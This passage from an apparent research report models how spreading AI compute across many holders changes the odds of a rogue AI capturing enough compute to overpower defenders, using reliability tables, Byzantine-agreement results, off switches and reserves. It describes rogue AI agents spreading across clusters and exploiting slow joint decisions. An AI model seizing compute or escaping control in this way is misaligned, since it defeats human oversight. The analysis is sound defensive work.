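| 10% of the world's compute | 0.22% | one ninth |
| 20% | 2.3% | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 6.0% | 3 times |
| 50% | 14.6% | 7 times |
| 100% | 20% | 10 times |

If a rogue AI could win with a tenth of the compute, ten small holders would each have to be nine times safer than the large one. The contest formula gives a result in between, because it includes losses of every size. If the rogue AI has only the compute it captures, the break-even risk is about 6.7% with m = 2. With m = 1, the chance of losing is proportional to the compute lost, and the break-even risk is 2%. Any risk above that at the small holders makes dispersal worse.

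The common-cause fraction matters as much as the threshold. For a loss of half the compute, the break-even risk for each small holder is 17.7% if the ten holders fail independently, 6.7% if the common-cause fraction is 30%, and 4% if it is 50%. The last figure is only twice the large holder's risk.

These figures assume that the probability of the common cause grows in proportion to each holder's total risk, which may be too pessimistic. If small holders are riskier only because of their own mistakes, such as careless staff or weak passwords, that probability would stay at 0.2%. The break-even risk would then be about 17.5%, nearly nine times the large holder's.

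## How many independent holders make a robust defence

The number of holders the defenders need depends on how large a loss they could survive, as did the break-even calculations in the last section. The chance that the defenders lose at least a given fraction of the world's compute in one year is a better guide than variance to how many holders they need.

### How much can the defenders afford to lose?

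A loss threshold follows from the lowest compute ratio the defenders would accept. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 0.1% of the world's compute and captures everything a fallen holder had. If the defenders want to keep a ratio of at least R to 1, the most they can lose, in percentage points, is

(99.9 − 0.1R) / (R + 1).

Defenders can lose about 50% of their compute to the rogue AI and still be level with it. They can lose 20% and keep a 4 to 1 advantage, or 9% and keep 10 to 1. To keep 100 to 1, they can lose only 0.9%.

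Nobody knows which of these ratios makes a fight contested. In the contest formula with m = 2, the defenders lose about 6% of fights at 4 to 1 and about 1% at 10 to 1, so someone who accepts a 1% risk of defeat would set the threshold near a tenth of the world's compute. The tables below use thresholds of a half, a fifth and a tenth, assuming in each case that the rogue AI captures the lost compute.

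### Counting the holders that must survive

Reliability engineers call a system "k-out-of-n" if it works as long as at least k of its n parts work. An aircraft that can fly on any two of its three engines is a 2-out-of-3 system. When holders have equal shares of the compute, the loss threshold determines k. If losing half the compute is a disaster, a defence with five holders can lose two (40%) but not three, so it is a 3-out-of-5 system. If losing a fifth is a disaster, it can't lose any, so it is a 5-out-of-5 system.

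The calculation uses the invented figures from earlier, a 2% annual risk for each holder and a common-cause fraction of 10%, so each holder has a 1.8% chance of falling separately. For three holders and a threshold of half, the chance that at least two fall separately is

3 × 0.018² × 0.982 + 0.018³ = 0.096%,

and adding the 0.2% for the common cause gives 0.30%. The table repeats this for other numbers of holders.

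| Equal holders | Share of each | Chance of losing half or more | A fifth or more | A tenth or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.30% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.21% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 17% | 0.21% | 0.66% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.20% | 1.5% | 16.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.20% | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.40% |

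If the defenders can survive any loss of less than half their compute, three independent holders are already much safer than one, but going beyond five adds almost no safety. The remaining 0.2% risk comes from a common cause of failure, which adding holders does not remove.

If losing a fifth of the compute is enough for disaster, five equal holders are more than four times as dangerous as one, because each has exactly a fifth and the fall of any one is enough. Two equal holders are worse than one for the same reason, even if disaster requires losing half. Dispersal helps only when the holders are small enough that several would have to fall to cause disaster.

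Risk changes unevenly as holders are added. It drops sharply from five holders to six, because two must then fall instead of one. It rises again to 1.5% at ten, where two falls are still enough but there are 45 possible pairs instead of 15. These jumps are so sharp partly because the calculation uses an exact threshold. In a real fight, the defenders' chances would barely differ between 19.9% and 20.0%, so six holders aren't really thirteen times safer than five.

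The largest share should be well below the threshold, both because of that blurriness and because staying just below it protects only against a single fall. If every holder has less than half the threshold, disaster takes at least three separate falls, and if every holder has less than a third, it takes at least four. The next table gives the smallest number of equal holders that meets each condition, with the resulting annual risk.

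| Separate falls needed | Threshold of half | Threshold of a fifth | Threshold of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 holders, 0.30% | 6 holders, 0.66% | 11 holders, 1.8% |
| Three | 5 holders, 0.21% | 11 holders, 0.29% | 21 holders, 0.81% |
| Four | 7 holders, 0.20% | 16 holders, 0.22% | 31 holders, 0.42% |

If the threshold is a tenth, eleven holders are hardly safer than one, because losing any two is enough to reach it and there are 55 possible pairs. A robust defence might therefore need about four holders, about a dozen, or more than thirty, depending on a threshold that nobody has measured. These numbers also assume that small holders are as secure as large ones, a condition that the break-even calculation showed is hard to meet when the threshold is low.

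### Networks that survive damage

Other fields have asked how much redundancy is enough, and their answers are easy to misapply. The best-known answer comes from Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer who was designing a communications network to survive an enemy attack. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) simulated an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations. He gave every station the same probability of being destroyed, then counted the survivors in the largest connected group. He deliberately made the measure conservative by counting all smaller groups as lost.

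Baran measured redundancy by the number of links. A network with the fewest links that can join all the stations has a redundancy level of 1, and one with twice as many has a level of 2. At a level of about 3, the network withstood very heavy attacks with almost no loss beyond the stations destroyed. Adding more links helped little. As attacks grew heavier, a network held up until some point and then deteriorated quickly.

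Baran's three or four counts links per station, relative to the minimum, in a network with hundreds of stations, so it is not a case for three or four holders. If each station has a 50% chance of destruction, about half survive, however well they are connected. Applied to compute, his result means that a few alternative connections between holders are enough to keep the survivors in touch.

Baran's model assumes that a destroyed station is gone, whereas a captured compute holder can attack the others. The case for extra links is therefore weaker for compute holders than for his stations.

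The benefit of adding holders depends on their risks being roughly independent. In an earlier paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), Baran advised planners to choose redundancy so that the disturbance looks roughly independent for each added element. If they fully achieve this, a linear increase in elements can bring an exponential payoff. The table shows how quickly that payoff runs out when independence is only partial. Going from three holders to five makes it about seventeen times less likely that separate falls will reach half the compute, but lowers the total risk only from 0.30% to 0.21%.

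### Members who lie

A compromised holder might keep talking to the others as though nothing had happened. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how a group can agree on a plan when some of its members are traitors. An army's generals are camped around a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

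Three generals can't do this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims the commander told him "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, because he receives the same messages either way. To be safe against a lying colleague, he has to obey the commander. But if the other lieutenant is also loyal and really did hear "retreat", he has to follow the same rule, so he retreats while the first attacks.

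Lamport and colleagues extended this to larger groups. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, three generals could each play the part of f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, which means four members for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. They also gave a procedure that works with these minimum numbers.

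With the figures used above, the number of traitors would exceed what the rule allows in 0.39% of years with four holders, 0.22% with seven and 0.20% with ten. On this test, too, adding holders beyond seven gains little.

The rule applies only when a member can misreport what another member said. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge and anyone can check, the loyal members can agree however many traitors there are, because a commander who sends two different orders exposes himself by signing both. Digital signatures meet this requirement as long as the rogue AI hasn't stolen the keys of holders it doesn't control. The loyal members must still be able to reach one another without relying on traitors to pass on messages. Holders that all coordinated through one cloud company's systems would fail that condition if the rogue AI took control of those systems.

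The 3f + 1 rule also counts members regardless of their size. Four holders could satisfy it even if one of them had 70% of the compute. If the rogue AI captured that holder, the other three could still agree on a response, but the AI would have more than twice their compute. A joint defence needs agreement, but satisfying the rule doesn't ensure that the members who agree have enough chips to win.

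### How many stocks are enough?

Investors face a familiar form of this question when they decide how many stocks to hold. According to *Equity portfolio diversification* (Alexeev and Tapon, 2013), the pioneering study by Evans and Archer (1968) found that eight to ten stocks on average capture most of the benefit of diversification. *How Many Stocks Make a Diversified Portfolio?* (Statman, 1987) rejected that figure and put the minimum at 30 stocks for an investor who borrows to invest more, and 40 for one who keeps some money in safe loans.

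Both studies measured risk by standard deviation, so their disagreement must be largely about how much leftover risk is worth removing. *Evans and Archer* (Benjelloun, 2010) tested the original study with two measures of risk and two ways of weighting the stocks. It defended the study's relevance but arrived at a still higher number, 40 to 50 stocks.

The biggest changes came from researchers who looked at bad outcomes rather than the average spread. In *Portfolio Diversification for Long Holding Periods*, Domian, Louton and Racine (2003) simulated investing $100,000 among 100 large American stocks for 20 years. Of the portfolios with 20 stocks, 5% ended with a shortfall of more than 28%, suggesting that 8 to 20 stocks may be too few for a long-term investor. Roni Israelov and Yin Chen found something similar when they tested model portfolios over the 25 years to 2019, according to Financial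 Advisor's *Former AQR Quant Says Wall Street Isn't Doing Portfolio Diversity Right*. A few dozen stocks matched the market much of the time, but avoiding "unlucky outcomes" took far more stocks.

For compute, ten equal holders with a 10% common-cause fraction get 82% of the reduction in standard deviation that an unlimited number would give, in line with Evans and Archer's finding. But if losing a tenth of the compute is a disaster, ten holders is the worst number in the table, with a 16.8% annual chance of such a loss. An investor who owns ten stocks can usually absorb the collapse of one. The defenders may not be able to absorb the loss of one holder, partly because the rogue AI may gain the compute they lose.

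### The holders that exist

Real holders have unequal shares of compute, so a table for equal holders doesn't apply to them directly. The method still works if the shares in each combination of holders are added up separately. The next table does this for the seven largest owners of AI chips at the end of 2025, and for the five leading American laboratories by the compute they used, with the same risk for each holder as before. For the owners, the remaining fifth of the world's compute belongs to many smaller holders, and the calculation assumes that it never falls all at once, except to a common cause. That assumption is a guess, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no full breakdown of the remainder.

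| Loss in a year | Actual owners | Eight equal owners | Five laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth or more | 7.2% | 13.7% | 8.9% |
| A fifth or more | 2.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| A third or more | 0.30% | 0.23% | 0.45% |
| Half or more | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.24% |

The column for the laboratories measures losses against their combined compute, not the world's.

The actual owners' effective number is 7.9, so the middle column, for eight equal owners, shows the risk it would suggest. That is accurate for the largest losses, since three of the biggest owners would have to fall for half the world's compute to be lost, and the chance of them falling separately is negligible. It is misleading for a loss of a fifth, where the actual risk is twice that of eight equal owners and slightly higher than that of a single owner with everything. Nearly all of that risk comes from Google, which holds more than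 a fifth of the world's compute even at the bottom of its estimated range, about 21%.

The actual owners are less likely than eight equal ones to lose a tenth of their compute, because only four of them have that much. Meta's share is close to a tenth, and a modestly lower estimate would reduce the risk from 7.2% to 5.5%. Anthropic has just over 19% of the laboratories' compute, and a slightly higher estimate would raise the laboratories' risk of losing a fifth from 3.9% to about 5.5%.

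These results suggest that splitting the largest holding would do the most good. If Google's chips belonged to two equal and independent companies, the annual chance of losing a fifth of the world's compute would drop from 2.2% to about 0.6%. Dividing the smaller holdings among twice as many companies would not change the figures in the owners' column. Two halves of one company with separate credentials, staff and management software could give some of the same protection without a breakup. But they would still share executives, suppliers and probably models, so a common-cause fraction of 10% between them looks optimistic.

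Growth could undo the benefit. In Epoch AI's deliberately naive projection, two developers end up with 80% of the world's compute between them. If each held 40%, the chance of losing at least a third in a year would be about 3.8%, while the chance of losing at least half would stay near 0.2%, so tracking only the larger loss would miss the increase in risk.

### A reserve on separate technology

Once there are enough holders, almost all the remaining risk comes from flaws they share, so it's natural to address those directly. The defenders could keep some compute in reserve with different chips, software, models and staff, so that it keeps working if a shared flaw disables everything else. Whether this helps depends on the size of the reserve and what happens to the rest of the compute.

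The table gives the compute ratio after a common cause has struck every holder outside the reserve. The rogue AI starts with 0.1% of the world's compute.

| Reserve | Everything else captured | A tenth captured, the rest off | A hundredth captured, the rest off | Everything else off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
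| 20% | 1 to 4 | 2.5 to 1 | 22 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 83 to 1 | 500 to 1 |

A small reserve is nearly useless if the rogue AI captures all the other compute. In the contest formula with m = 2, a 10% reserve would give the defenders a 1.2% chance of winning. Keeping a 3 to 1 compute advantage would require holding 75% of all compute in reserve, which is too much to set aside. The reserve has to be large enough to fight with as well as able to survive the common cause.

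The right-hand columns are much more encouraging. In these, owners have cut the power or stopped a flawed model everywhere, so nobody can use the main fleets for the time being. Even a 5% reserve then gives the defenders some usable compute, and 10% gives them a comfortable lead unless the rogue AI has kept more than about 1% of the rest. A reserve therefore works best alongside reliable off switches. It also makes owners more willing to use them, since a shutdown would no longer leave the defenders without compute.

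The closest thing to such a reserve today is Google's TPUs, which exist for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, so a flaw in Nvidia's firmware or drivers could affect a huge share of it at once. Google designs its own TPUs, which amount to about 18% of the world's compute. If every other AI chip stopped working for both sides, the TPUs alone would outmatch a rogue AI with 0.1% of the world's compute by about 185 to 1. If the rogue AI captured all the other chips, the TPUs would be outnumbered more than 4 to 1.

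Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips add some variety. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China during 2025, measured by rated speed. Epoch AI also reports that Microsoft and Meta make far fewer custom chips than Google or Amazon.

Different chips protect only against faults in the chips and their software. Google owned all the TPUs at the end of 2025, so an intruder in its management systems could take any TPU reserve along with the rest of its fleet. Sales to outside customers, such as the large order from Anthropic, would spread TPUs among more companies. But Anthropic's models already run on Google's and Amazon's clouds as well as on Nvidia chips, so a hidden fault in one of those models would be present on different kinds of chip. An independent reserve would need a separate model, and somebody would have to check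 that it didn't share the other models' weaknesses.

Cost is the other obstacle, since no company would leave a tenth of the world's compute idle as a public service. The reserve would have to do ordinary work in normal times, which would expose it to the same risks as other machines. A smaller reserve of chips already kept apart for government or scientific use might be realistic, but at 1% of the world's compute it would give defenders only a 10 to 1 advantage, even if every other machine were off and the rogue AI had gained no more compute.

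### Slower decisions

A larger group takes longer to act together. The procedure that Lamport and colleagues describe for unsigned messages takes 9 messages to agree on a single order among four members with one traitor, 156 among seven with two, and 3,609 among ten with three. Computers can exchange thousands of messages almost instantly, so the serious delay comes from people, who have to understand the evidence, consult lawyers and accept the losses from a shutdown.

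Suppose a rogue AI has captured one of n equal holders, and the others have to approve a joint response. The time each takes to decide is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 12 hours. The table compares requiring unanimous approval with requiring only a majority. The last column multiplies the captured share by the time until everyone approves, to show how much computing the rogue AI gets in the meantime.

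| Equal holders | Hours until all approve | Hours until a majority approves | Captured compute, in hours of the whole world's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | 34 | 9 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 43 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 54 | 8 | 1.1 |

A unanimous decision takes longer as the group grows, because everyone has to wait for the slowest member. A majority vote doesn't, because a larger group has more members who might answer early. Even under unanimity, the share of compute the rogue AI captures shrinks faster than the delay grows, so it ends up with less compute when the group is larger.

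Delay gives the rogue AI time to spread. The July agents spread across several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, and every unanimous decision in the table takes longer than that. If the compromise can spread between holders, a group of fifty that must decide unanimously might lose several more members while it deliberates. A majority rule avoids most of that delay, but it still depends on enough members trusting the same evidence.

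The most urgent steps, such as cutting off a compromised partner or switching off one's own fleet, don't need a joint decision. In the Byzantine generals problem, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats by default. Holders could agree in advance on a similar default, so that a partner automatically loses its access if it stops answering or can't prove that it still controls its machines. False alarms would interrupt service to real customers, so companies would resist such a rule.

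Pooling the survivors' compute requires cooperation, but an emergency agreement that fixes in advance which companies will lend chips to which others could fail if the named lender has fallen. A similar problem appeared in Baran's simulations. Stations with three separate routes assigned before an attack did markedly worse than stations that could look for any surviving route afterwards, even when stations or links were only slightly unreliable.
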